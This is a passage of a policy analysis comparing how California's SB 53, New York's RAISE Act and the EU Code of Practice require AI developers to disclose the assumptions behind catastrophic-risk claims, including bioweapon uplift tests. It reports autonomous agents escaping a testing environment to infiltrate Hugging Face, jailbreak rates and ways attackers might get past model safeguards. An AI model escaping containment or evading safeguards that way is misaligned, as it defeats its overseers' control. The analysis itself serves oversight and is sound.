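The legislature's findings at the start of SB 53 suggest a stricter duty. In finding (l), the legislature declares that some developers' voluntary reporting is not consistent or sufficient enough to protect the public, and that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" is necessary. Standardised reports would presumably let readers compare two developers' claims. Readers can't do that if one developer tested novices with the filters on, the other tested biologists with them off, and neither says so.

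Under subdivision (c)(4), by contrast, a developer is "encouraged, but not required" to make disclosures that match or exceed industry best practices. The reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, which covers both attackers and safeguards, could plausibly count as best practice. Even if the whole industry adopted it, (c)(4) would still allow each developer to publish less.

Legislative findings can help a court choose between two readings of an unclear word, but they don't create duties, and a specific clause normally prevails over a general statement of purpose. A lawyer arguing for fuller reports could reply that (c)(4) treats the four summaries as required and makes only improvements on them optional. That is correct, but it doesn't settle what an adequate summary contains, so the lawyer would still need a reason to treat the assumptions as part of the minimum.

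The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written to advise legislators, notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Reports under SB 53 will therefore follow the same headings, but the material under them may not be comparable.

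### The assumptions inside "catastrophic risk"

The required summaries cover only assessments of "catastrophic risk", and the definition of that term in section 22757.11 contains assumptions of its own. A developer doesn't have to summarise its work on dangers outside the definition.

For biological and other weapons of mass destruction, the definition covers a model "providing expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing them. The phrase specifies the quality of the help but not who receives it, so expert-level advice counts whether it goes to a novice or a biologist. A developer could therefore compare its model's answers with a specialist's without deciding what kind of attacker it is worried about.

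The phrase also sets a lower limit on the help that counts. A novice may mostly need patient help with tasks that any laboratory technician can do. A developer could argue that such help is not expert-level, even if the novice would have failed without it.

The rest of the definition weakens that argument. It counts only a risk that the model will "materially contribute" to harm on a catastrophic scale, and nobody can judge that without some idea of who might act on the model's answers. The developer therefore has to make an assumption about attackers, as it does when estimating probability under the Code, but California's law has no reporting clause that might require it to disclose that assumption.

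The definition treats cyberattacks much more narrowly, counting an attack only if the model conducts it "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". In July 2026, a swarm of autonomous agents broke out of an internal testing environment and infiltrated the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). A similar attack would fall within the definition if it caused enough harm.

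The definition would seem to exclude an attack by a criminal gang that used a model to find weaknesses and write malicious code while a person chose each target, even if the attack caused a $2 billion blackout. The text doesn't specify whose oversight counts. Read literally, it excludes an attack even when the only human overseeing the agents is the criminal using them. A court might reject that reading and count only oversight by someone trying to prevent harm, but little in the wording supports this. A developer could therefore summarise its tests of autonomous hacking and omit every test of how much the model helps human hackers.

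The definition also excludes risk from information that is already publicly available "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. This sets a baseline, much like the search-engine comparison in the sample claim. The exclusion is reasonable, since a model that only repeats an encyclopedia adds little danger. But SB 53 does not require the developer to measure the baseline or disclose what it counted as public.

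How much the exclusion removes depends on how the word "form" is read. The steps of a method might be scattered across twenty published papers, while a model puts them in order and explains them to a beginner. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection drew a similar distinction between a search engine, which might direct someone to information about deadly pathogens, and a frontier model, which can synthesise that information and guide the user. On that view, the exclusion covers output that repeats published information, but not output that synthesises it and guides the user. A developer that read the exclusion more broadly could discard every test question with a published answer, without having to say so in its summary.

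Finally, the deaths or damage must arise from a single incident. If someone used a model to carry out ten separate attacks that each killed 20 people, the 200 deaths might not meet the definition, because no single attack killed more than 50. The July draft set a higher threshold of more than 100 people but also counted harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct", so it would probably have covered these attacks.

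Developers can still assess and report all these dangers, and a framework might commit them to doing so. But if a transparency report doesn't mention human-led hacking, it doesn't follow that the developer looked for the danger and found none.

### New York's version, line by line

The RAISE Act as amended in 2026 copies most of SB 53. The two laws require the same contents in a transparency report, but their framework requirements differ slightly, as the text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster, is therefore slightly inaccurate in describing both the mandated frameworks and the transparency reports as "identical".

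| Subject | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of catastrophic risk | 22757.11(c) | 1420(3), in the same terms |
| Framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" ten subjects | Describes "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten |
| Basic items in the transparency report | Seven | The same seven |
| Summaries from large developers | Four | The same four |
| Industry best practice | "Encouraged, but not required" | No clause |
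| Schedule for internal-use summaries, if not quarterly | Developer chooses it | Developer requests it and the state office must agree |
| Rules on what developers report | No general power | Office may make rules and consider further requirements |

New York uses the same definition as California, so reports under its law can omit the same dangers, including help to human hackers. The New York legislature also adopted a nearly identical finding that "mandatory, standardized, and objective" disclosures are necessary.

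The words "in detail" apply to all ten subjects in the framework, including thresholds and mitigations. A developer that wrote only "we set thresholds for biological capability" would plainly fall short. One that defined its threshold as "meaningful help with biological weapons" would have a better case, but that definition doesn't specify whom the model must help. It is hard to call the description detailed when a tester can't use it to decide which people to recruit.

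New York probably requires developers to disclose somewhat more than California does about the attacker they assume, at least where their thresholds concern help to people, because a threshold for dangerous help can hardly be precise without specifying the kind of attacker. A developer could object that the ten subjects don't include attackers, and that a duty to describe a subject in detail doesn't add another subject. That is a reasonable argument for leaving out the attacker's budget or equipment, but a weaker one for leaving out the kind of attacker.

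However, the extra detail belongs in the framework, not in the transparency report, which contains the test results for a particular model. Section 1421(3) of the RAISE Act, like SB 53, requires only summaries in that report. In its New York framework, a developer might explain how it tests with and without safeguards, but then report only that its newest model passed. Since the developer must follow its framework, readers could infer that it ran both kinds of test, but they would not learn how much the results differed.

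New York's omission of the encouragement clause makes a smaller difference. It does not make best practice compulsory. It only removes a sentence that developers could have quoted in response to complaints that a summary had too little detail. The omission may matter more if the state makes rules, because a rule requiring disclosures to match best practice would not contradict anything in the Act.

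### What New York's regulator has done so far

Section 1429 authorises an office within the Department of Financial Services to adopt rules implementing the Act. The office "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it determines that doing so would facilitate safety and transparency. The examples given are information after a critical safety incident, plans and protocols for sharing, and the transmission of frameworks to the office. The list is expressly open-ended, so a rule requiring developers to state the attacker, access conditions and safeguard status for each test they summarise would fit the wording fairly well.

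Two objections that a developer might raise do not look strong. The first is that the office may only "consider" such requirements, but that power would be pointless if the office could never adopt one. The second is that the examples concern incidents and frameworks instead of test results, but the Act's stated purpose is transparency about risk.

SB 53 doesn't let either California agency with a role in updating the law add an item to the transparency report, so the legislature would have to amend the statute to add one, such as a statement of assumptions. The Office of Emergency Services can designate federal standards for incident reporting that developers may follow in place of the state's. The Department of Technology can recommend changes to the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers.

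Davis Wright Tremaine notes that New York's Department of Financial Services has been a leader in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade and may seek a similar role in AI. So far its work under the RAISE Act has been mostly administrative. On 21 September 2026, Governor Hochul announced the first full-time hire of the new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) names the appointee as Marc Gilman, deputy director for the RAISE Act. Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reports that Hochul also said the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". Requiring a kill switch would not by itself give anyone more information about a risk assessment.

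WRFA lists "quarterly assessments of catastrophic risks" among the documents that developers must file with DIGIT, but the statute requires only summaries of the assessments that concern developers' internal use of their models. The sample claim is about misuse by outsiders, so it would not normally appear in these summaries.

By mid-November, DIGIT had opened registration for large developers, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*. Registration covers details such as ownership and contacts. The office appears to have issued no rule or guidance on what transparency reports must contain, so developers preparing for 1 January 2027 have only the statute's text to work from.

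A pending bill, which supporters call the RAISE Act 2.0, would instead require developers to submit quarterly reports on how far they had automated their AI research, and would have state-licensed examiners evaluate their safety practices and risk assessments. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced it at the end of October 2026. It would cover companies that had spent more than $1 billion on developing frontier models over three years, which would bring in well-funded developers with little revenue.

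Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that such examiners could critically evaluate companies' claims. To do that, an examiner would have to find out which attacker and safeguards a company assumed in making a claim, though the public might still see only the summary.

### What earlier drafts demanded

Both legislatures considered drafts that would have revealed more of developers' assumptions. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a shift in state bills from liability towards transparency, partly in response to the controversy over SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. As part of that shift, the drafts also moved from fairly specific disclosures to more general ones.

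The July 2025 version of SB 53 required a "safety and security protocol" instead of a framework. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the protocol had to describe "in specific detail" how the developer tested for catastrophic risks, including misuse, and how it judged whether its mitigations worked. The protocol also had to state how far outsiders could reproduce the developer's assessments. A developer could have stated that outsiders could not reproduce them at all, but readers would then have known how much they had to take on trust.

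The July version of the bill also required more in the transparency report. Developers would have had to publish the results of risk assessments, whereas the final law requires only summaries. If an outside firm had tested the model under contract, the developer would also have had to publish that firm's results and state how much access the firm had before launch, for how long, whether it was independent, and what constraints the developer had placed on it. These details help readers judge how far to trust a reassuring result. The final law requires only a summary of "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

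If a developer concluded that a deployment would pose a catastrophic risk, the July draft required it to explain why it was going ahead and to disclose "any limitations in the assessments" behind the decision. A statement such as "we tested only novices" would fit naturally in such a disclosure. Because the requirement applied only in that case, a developer that reported "no meaningful help with biological weapons" would not have had to list any limitations, although its readers would have had the most use for them.

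In July, the committee proposed strengthening the bill with amendments that would have required developers to include capability thresholds in the transparency report as well as the protocol, disclose when a model exceeded one, and undergo annual independent audits from 2030. By September, legislators had instead weakened the bill to meet opponents' concerns. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the changes, which included dropping the audits, "simplifying disclosure requirements" and withholding assessments of internal use from the public. When legislators rewrote the definition, they also cut "or assist in" from the cyberattack clause, so it no longer covers help to human hackers.

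New York's early drafts were even more demanding. Print A of the bill (New York State Senate, S. 6953-A) would have required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail "for third parties to replicate the testing procedure", and to keep the record for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years. Nobody can replicate a test without knowing which version of the model to use, with which tools, and whether the filters were on, so developers would have had to record access conditions and safeguard status for every test. They would not have had to publish the record, though.

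The protocol in print A, which developers had to publish with appropriate redactions, came closer to a public statement of assumptions. It had to describe in detail how the developer's tests assessed whether someone could misuse the model, modify it, run it with more computing power or combine it with other software. These are mostly access conditions. The protocol also had to describe protections against unauthorised access and misuse, "including by sophisticated actors", which would have ruled out a plan that considered only amateurs.

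Even print A's definition of harm depended on who the attacker was. It attributed harm inflicted by a human to the developer only if the developer's activities had made it "substantially easier or more likely" for that person to inflict it. A developer can't judge whether something has become easier without asking for whom, and the answer will often differ between a novice and a biologist. The final Act's phrase "expert-level assistance" does not require developers to ask that question in the same way.

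The legislature passed a later print, S. 6953-B, in June 2025. The version that Hochul signed kept the safety and security protocol, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The 2026 amendments repealed that version before it took effect. The article describes the protocol's requirements as overlapping with those of the present framework but not identical to them, and quotes the view that the framework puts more emphasis on risk assessment and mitigation.

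According to Davis Wright Tremaine, Hochul objected that the original bill lacked "adequate specificity", and she and the legislature responded by aligning it with California's law. Despite her objection, the new text is less specific than print A about how a developer tests for misuse, though it is more specific about some other things, such as which items a transparency report must list.

### The sample claim under both laws

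Suppose the invented developer is large. It bases its claim of "no meaningful help with biological weapons" on two scores. Novices using the filtered public app scored 8%, and biologists using a helpful-only version with search tools scored 41%.

| Fact behind the claim | Must the developer publish it under SB 53? | Under the RAISE Act? |
|---|---|---|
| That it ran both tests | Probably, if it ran them under its framework | Same |
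| Both scores | Probably not, if it summarises the results in words | Same |
| Safeguard status in each test | No | No |
| Access conditions in each test | No | No |
| Score with a search engine and no model | No | No |
| Threshold for "meaningful help" | Yes, in the framework, in general terms | Yes, in the framework, in detail |
| Kind of attacker the developer assumes | Only if its framework commits it to saying so | Probably, in the framework |
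| That attacker's money and time | No | No |

The developer might cover all four summaries in four sentences: "We tested the model for help with biological weapons, with both novices and trained biologists. It did not reach our threshold. An outside firm took part in one test. We applied the filters that our framework prescribes for models of this kind." If these statements are true, the developer has a good argument that it has complied with the summary requirements of both laws. The wording may still be misleading because it omits that biologists did five times as well without the filters, but that is a separate legal question.

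This short report is still better than the bare claim. It mentions the biologists, so a reader knows to ask about them, and the framework should show what the threshold was. If the threshold was "substantial help to a person without laboratory training", the reader could also see that the biologists' 41% did not affect the verdict, and could disagree with the developer about whether it should have.

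A less candid developer could omit the biologist test altogether, because both laws require summaries only of assessments conducted under the framework. If the framework provides for novice tests and the developer ran the biologist test as a separate research project, the summaries need not include the 41% result. A signatory to the Code that has the result could not omit it this way, because its Model Report must include every evaluation result relevant to understanding the risk.

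A developer with a more specific framework could have to disclose more about the same tests, because both states require developers to comply with the frameworks they write. If a developer committed in its framework to testing every new model with safeguards on and off, against both novices and trained biologists, and to publishing each score with the test conditions, it would have to publish almost the whole table behind the sample claim.

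New York could reduce that difference without new legislation by adopting a rule under section 1429 that requires each summary to state who was tested, the model version, the tools and the safeguards in force. For the sample claim, this would add about two lines to the transparency report.

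## Who gets to read the assumptions, and what may be withheld?

In the EU, the regulator reads much more than the public does. In California and New York, officials and the public mostly read the same short document, and neither sees what a developer leaves out of it.

Suppose the invented developer's files contain the sentence "We tested the biologists with the filters off" and a similar sentence about models that only its own staff use. Who gets to read each sentence depends on which document it appears in.

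| Document | Officials who would read the sentence | Would the public read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model Report under the Code | The AI Office | Only if the developer puts it in a public summary |
| Transparency report in either state | The same text as the public | Only if the developer includes it and does not redact it |
| Internal-use summary in California | Staff with a specific need to know, if the developer includes it | No |
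| Internal-use summary in New York | The state office and any government body it sends the summary to, if the developer includes it | No |

### What the AI Office receives

Measure 7.7 of the Code requires a signatory to give the AI Office its Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. The signatory may redact only what "national security laws to which Signatories are subject" require it to redact. It can't redact passages to protect trade secrets or to avoid discussing its safeguards. The measure doesn't specify whose national security laws count, so American law presumably counts for an American developer, which could then lawfully withhold the results of a biological test if the US government classified them.

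The report may also arrive late. If the AI Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory can send an interim report and take up to 15 more business days to send the full one. The interim report needs to cover only the reasons for accepting the risk (Measure 7.2) and any material changes to the wider risk landscape (Measure 7.5). Test conditions come under Measure 7.3, so for about three weeks after launch the AI Office might have the developer's reasoning but not the sentence about the filters.

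Commercial secrecy can't explain that gap, because the interim report must cover some very sensitive subjects. The examples that Samwald and colleagues give under Measure 7.5 include new architectures that use computing power much more efficiently, and scaling laws that suggest new ways to improve models.

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and others who apply the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain, including trade secrets. An AI Office official who learned that biologists had completed 41% of the tasks with the filters off could question the developer about it, but could not simply publish the figure to correct a reassuring press release. The developer remains free to publish it, and Measure 7.7 mentions a public link as one way to deliver a Model Report.

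### What the public receives under the Code

Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The signatory makes the first judgement about what is necessary. The measure would have almost no effect if a signatory could decline to publish on the grounds that its own staff and the AI Office can assess the risk without the public's help.

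A broader reading makes more sense because outside researchers can find mistakes in a test, and a company that screens orders for synthetic DNA could set better checks if it knew what help novices can now get. One of the Code's recitals supports this reading, since it recognises that involving academics and civil society is important for understanding what models do.

Even when a developer must publish a summary, it need only describe the assessment results and the safeguards at a high level. A statement such as "tested with filters off" is strictly neither a result nor a safeguard, so the developer could leave it out. The developer may also remove material to protect its safeguards or sensitive commercial information, and Measure 10.2 doesn't require it to say where it did so.

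Some models need no public summary. Appendix 2 exempts a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks the signatory has good reason to think acceptable. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences. The signatory must also foresee no materially different risk scenario and know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. A flagship model that clearly outperforms its predecessors would not qualify, so the exemption mainly suits smaller or cheaper models.

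The exemption still depends on assumptions that the public can't see. A developer whose scenarios include only novices might foresee no new scenario for a model that would mainly help biologists. The benchmark condition might reveal the difference, but only if the benchmarks cover what biologists would ask. The reference model may have had little scrutiny, because a model released before the Code's publication can qualify without having gone through the Code's assessment process. Measure 7.7 contains no matching exemption, so the AI Office should still receive a Model Report.

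### What the state laws let developers remove

California and New York make publication the default but let developers redact. Section 22757.12(f) of SB 53 (AGORA's copy) and section 1421(5) of the RAISE Act (New York State Senate's text) use almost the same words. A developer may redact what is "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the redacted text for five years.

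If the developer redacted the sentence about filters, a reader might see a note saying that the developer had removed test conditions to protect public safety. The reader would then at least know to ask about those conditions.

These redaction rules apply only to information that the developer included in the document. Because the states require only summaries, a developer can leave information out instead. It doesn't have to explain the omission, and the five-year rule doesn't apply. A developer that writes a full account and redacts half of it therefore has more duties than one that writes a short, vague summary.

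Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report shows how much a developer can withhold without redacting anything. The report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal evaluations and a survey of how staff used the models, and gave only summaries of the results. METR noted that it contained no specific redactions on which Anthropic had requested comment.

Redactions under the state laws also keep information from more people than redactions under the Code. Neither state requires a developer to send officials an unredacted copy of its transparency report, so a trade secret removed from the public version is missing from the regulator's version too. New York's office could probably change this through rulemaking.

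### Confidential summaries of internal use

A developer's own use of its models can be riskier than its customers' use. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) points out that AI companies often run more advanced models internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Most of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were copies of an unreleased research model. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that would normally block high-risk cyber activity to test the agents' abilities, so the test condition was itself part of the danger.

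California's Office of Emergency Services must limit access to internal-use summaries to personnel with "a specific need to know", and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The office and the Attorney General may share critical safety incident reports and whistleblower reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. The statute neither includes internal-use summaries in this permission nor expressly forbids sharing them, but the omission and the need-to-know rule together suggest that the summaries should stay within the office.

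New York's office has more freedom. It may send internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities" at its discretion. That phrase is not limited to bodies within New York, so it could cover a federal agency or another state's regulator. The office must also consider sending the summaries to the state's Attorney General where appropriate.

The RAISE Act also exempts these summaries from public-records requests, but the exemption appears to contain a drafting mistake. It refers to reports made under section 1421, whereas the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. Someone requesting a summary could argue that the exemption doesn't cover it. The argument would probably fail, because the Act elsewhere requires a confidential way to submit the summaries and limits who may see them, and no other reports fit the exemption's description.

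The public might still learn something from the annual reports that New York's office must produce from 2028. The reports may include any information the office considers relevant to frontier model safety, provided it doesn't compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The office could perhaps report how many developers had assessed internal models with their safeguards off, without naming them. The equivalent reports from California's Office of Emergency Services, due from January 2027, cover only critical safety incidents.

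Narayan proposes that states share confidential safety reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. New York is a natural place to start because its AI office is part of the Department of Financial Services and already has the power to share summaries. California would have a weaker legal basis for sharing its own. Sharing would bring the summaries to more officials but wouldn't add detail, so if a developer hadn't mentioned that its internal model ran without filters, every state would receive the same incomplete summary.

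### What Anthropic let METR see and publish

A recent dispute over withheld evidence concerns how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic gave the evaluator METR extensive access to internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes METR's list, which includes training metrics, computing use, benchmark scores for internal models, forecasts and staff interviews. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the access lasted from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

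Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the published assessment. METR had the right to disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR still published its main conclusions, with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

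Readers can still examine the part of the argument that uses a score combining many benchmarks. In METR's main analysis, as Brinsa reports it, that score rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Under different assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks, the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9. Readers can decide how much weight such a wide range deserves.

Readers can't check the unreleased models' scores, though, and those scores matter. Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at public models could still claim there had been a single jump and no lasting change of pace. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further progress. According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

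METR also had a private version of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The public and private versions differed on a point relevant to that judgement. According to Brinsa, the public version stated that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, but by less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just under two and described it as more likely too high than too low, but stated that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. Training data and research methods might well help a competitor, but it is harder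 to see how one would benefit from learning that Anthropic was uncertain about the speed-up.

The dispute has since reached the British Parliament. On 4 December 2026, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give a House of Commons committee the unredacted assessment. White called the redacted information highly commercially sensitive, but accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that a good reason not to publish the material did not prevent Anthropic from sharing it in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

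Byrne was asking for the full text on confidential terms, which is much the same arrangement the Code gives the AI Office. METR's assessment is not a Model Report, so Measure 7.7 does not apply to it. But if the Code required a signatory to include the same information in a Model Report, the signatory could not withhold it from the AI Office on the grounds that it might help competitors.

An independent reader can also check whether a developer's redactions are reasonable, even though the public can't read the redacted passages. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts. METR concluded that the redactions were justified on balance and that Anthropic had marked them accurately. Neither state law requires such a check.

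### Would stating the assumptions help an attacker?

Developers have good reasons to withhold some details of their tests. The exact prompts that got past a filter could help someone repeat the attack, and a list of the laboratory problems that a model solved could show an attacker what to ask. Even a test score can be sensitive, because publishing that biologists did five times as well with a version that had no safeguards would show thieves that the weights were worth stealing.

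The assumptions themselves are usually much less revealing. "The attacker is a trained biologist with no accomplices" doesn't disclose a method, and "We used a helpful-only version" doesn't give anyone access to that version. The Code itself includes a fairly precise description of the attacker for model theft. A developer that described its misuse attacker in similar detail would reveal little that a real attacker could use. It wouldn't give away much to competitors either, since they can think of the same kinds of attacker themselves.

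The main exception is a weakness that still exists. A statement that biological filters don't run on contractors' conversations, for example, could tell an attacker which accounts to target. This risk justifies delaying disclosure, but not withholding the information permanently. Anthropic disclosed a gap of this kind about four months after closing it, when the information was of little use to attackers but still helped readers judge the company's earlier safety claims. A regulator bound by confidentiality could have known about the gap while it was still open.

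## What do published risk reports state when checked against these rules?

Anthropic's September 2026 system card names the attackers it considers for biological misuse and the tools and model version its testers used. No rule clearly required Anthropic to publish most of this. The card's executive summary gives the conclusion and mentions one of the attackers, but leaves out the tools and the model version. OpenAI, Google and xAI (now also called SpaceXAI) organise their documents differently, and some of OpenAI's and xAI's prominent claims describe how a model behaves without mentioning an attacker.

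Documents from four developers show what developers have been able to publish under the rules so far, but not how common an omission is across the industry or what the AI Office receives in private. New York's law isn't in force yet, so none of these documents had to meet it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole Code in 2025, while xAI signed only its Safety and Security chapter.

### The assumed attacker

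Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic judges biological and chemical misuse against two thresholds, each defined for a different kind of attacker. A model crosses the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" (for example, an undergraduate degree in science or engineering) to make or obtain a known kind of weapon and use it. A model crosses the second, CB-2, if it would let a well-resourced team develop a novel weapon without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists.

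A reader can tell from these two descriptions, for example, that the trained biologist in the sample claim falls somewhere between them, because that person has more than a basic background but isn't necessarily trying to invent anything new.

Anthropic does not specify a budget, deadline or laboratory for either attacker, so "well-resourced" could describe a wealthy cult or a national weapons programme. Anthropic was more specific in its explanation of Fable 5's biology safeguards, which cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive chemical or biological weapons programmes and warned that raw access to frontier models could accelerate them. The CB-2 threshold concerns expertise, but a state programme may already employ the rare specialist, in which case it would gain more speed than expertise from the model.

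The test participants also differ from the CB-1 attacker. The human-run results in the system card come from specialists in biological and chemical defence, PhD-level biologists and Anthropic's own STEM Fellows, who found that they had to draw on their subject expertise to get useful answers. Anthropic lists non-expert testing among its methods, but the results include no separate score for people with only a basic technical background. Anthropic explains that it may spend less effort on a threshold like this one because it already treats its recent models as having CB-1 capabilities and applies the matching safeguards, so another trial with novices would be unlikely to change what it does.

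OpenAI specified the kind of attacker its risk threshold assumed before the EU duties applied. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* (July 2025) states that the company would treat the product as having "High capability" in biology and chemistry. The threshold for that level was that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI lacked definitive evidence that the model could do this, but activated the associated safeguards as a precaution. The word "novice" shows that the threshold isn't about trained biologists.

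Google's wording has been more general. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) refers in its threat modelling to "threat actors" who gain "meaningful uplift", meaning a real increase in what they can do. On their own, those words could describe either a student or a state laboratory. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has about a page on threat modelling for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. Its assessment of loss-of-control risk includes about three pages headed "Key assumptions", but the part on biological misuse has no such heading. This may only be a difference in layout, because a developer can also describe its attackers under "Threat Modeling".

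xAI starts from a different unit of analysis. In xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), the company explains that its safety evaluations focus on "individual model behaviors", which it sorts into vulnerability to abuse, worrying tendencies such as deceiving users, and dual-use abilities. Anthropic instead studies whether its model can help a threat actor through long tasks with many steps, and it contrasts this with studying single questions and answers. The choice matters because a developer can measure how often a model refuses without deciding who is asking. It can't measure help with a long project without some idea of what the person could already do alone.

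The Code probably requires all four companies to name the kind of attacker in the Model Reports they send to the AI Office, but SB 53 doesn't require this in a transparency report. A developer that publicly mentions novices or world-leading specialists is therefore either volunteering the information or repeating it from its framework.

### Tools and access

In most of Anthropic's human-run tests, participants used a model with extended thinking (a setting that gives it more time to reason), web search and research tools. In one exercise, Anthropic paired five PhD-level biologists with specialists in using language models and gave them 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two teams included plant pathologists, and three had general microbiologists.

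The plant pathology teams scored slightly higher overall than the generalist teams, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two apart, and the strongest generalist team beat one of the plant pathology teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who gave a view thought the task would have been impossible without the model. These results describe what trained scientists can do with expert help in prompting. Someone working alone through the public app would have neither the training nor the help, so a reader who didn't know the scientists were paired with prompting experts could easily draw the wrong conclusion about what the public can do.

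The tools also affected the results for the next version. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of a similar exercise with that model, in which teams reported significant operational problems. Anthropic attributed these to "specific product surfaces and tool use" and not necessarily to the model's ability. If so, the score partly measures the software, and an attacker with better software around the same model might do better than the teams did.

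An attacker's route to the model matters as much as the tools. When Anthropic released the next version in November, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) described the same split as before. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for Mythos through a verification programme. An attacker therefore has at least two routes through Anthropic's own products: getting past Fable's filters, or passing as a legitimate laboratory to get Mythos. Anthropic's listed protections for CB-1 risk include "access controls for guard exemptions", which address the second route, and security against theft of the weights, which addresses a third.

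Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon also covers a trusted access scheme, the Fairwind Program. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) states that users can run the model as a single agent or in a multi-agent mode. Both statements describe the product. To judge a test result, a reader also needs a statement of which access route or mode the testers used.

Access to a model can change after its developer publishes a report. OpenAI (2026) lists changes to its system card for GPT-6 Astra, and on 29 September it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents built on that model. A dated public list of changes is a simple way to show readers which product a claim covered, but SB 53 doesn't require one.

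### The tested version and its safeguards

Anthropic describes safeguard status in considerable detail, but its statements aren't fully consistent. In its summary of findings, it writes that it ran "all the evaluations in this section" on the final version of Mythos 5.1. Two pages later, it explains that several of the reported results come from an earlier helpful-only version because refusals had lowered some scores. The automated tests for CB-2 used the final version, while participants in the human-run tests generally used the earlier one.

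The two statements could be compatible if "this section" means only the short summary, but that summary contains conclusions and no evaluations. A careful reader will trust the later, more detailed account. Even then, the phrase "several scores" leaves some doubt about which version produced each automated CB-1 result, because Anthropic doesn't label each result with its version. The Code requires signatories to describe in their Model Reports how results differ between versions, so the AI Office could fairly expect those labels.

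Anthropic's card describes Mythos 5.1 in one place as having "no safeguards" and in another as the same model as Fable with "more permissive safeguards". Mythos still refuses some requests, which is why the testers needed a helpful-only version. "Safeguards off" can therefore mean that a developer has removed the external filters, the refusal training or both, and a report needs to specify which.

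xAI's earlier reporting shows what depends on that distinction. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes xAI's claim that its "models refuse almost all harmful requests" even without filters. According to xAI, the models answered none of those requests by default and 1% with a jailbreak. This claim does state a test condition, since the filters were off. But the refusal training was still on, so the 1% would be of little use in judging what a thief could do after fine-tuning the stolen weights. The post called xAI's claims dubious, and complained that the company didn't explain what its "filters" were or how well they worked.

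The same post criticised Google for publishing almost no information about its safeguards. Google's October 2026 report has much more, with eight pages on misuse safeguards. Separate parts cover which requests the safeguards apply to and how well they resist attack, including attacks aimed at chemical and biological harm. The Code's duties began between the two reports, but Google may have had other reasons to write more, such as the criticism itself or a more capable model.

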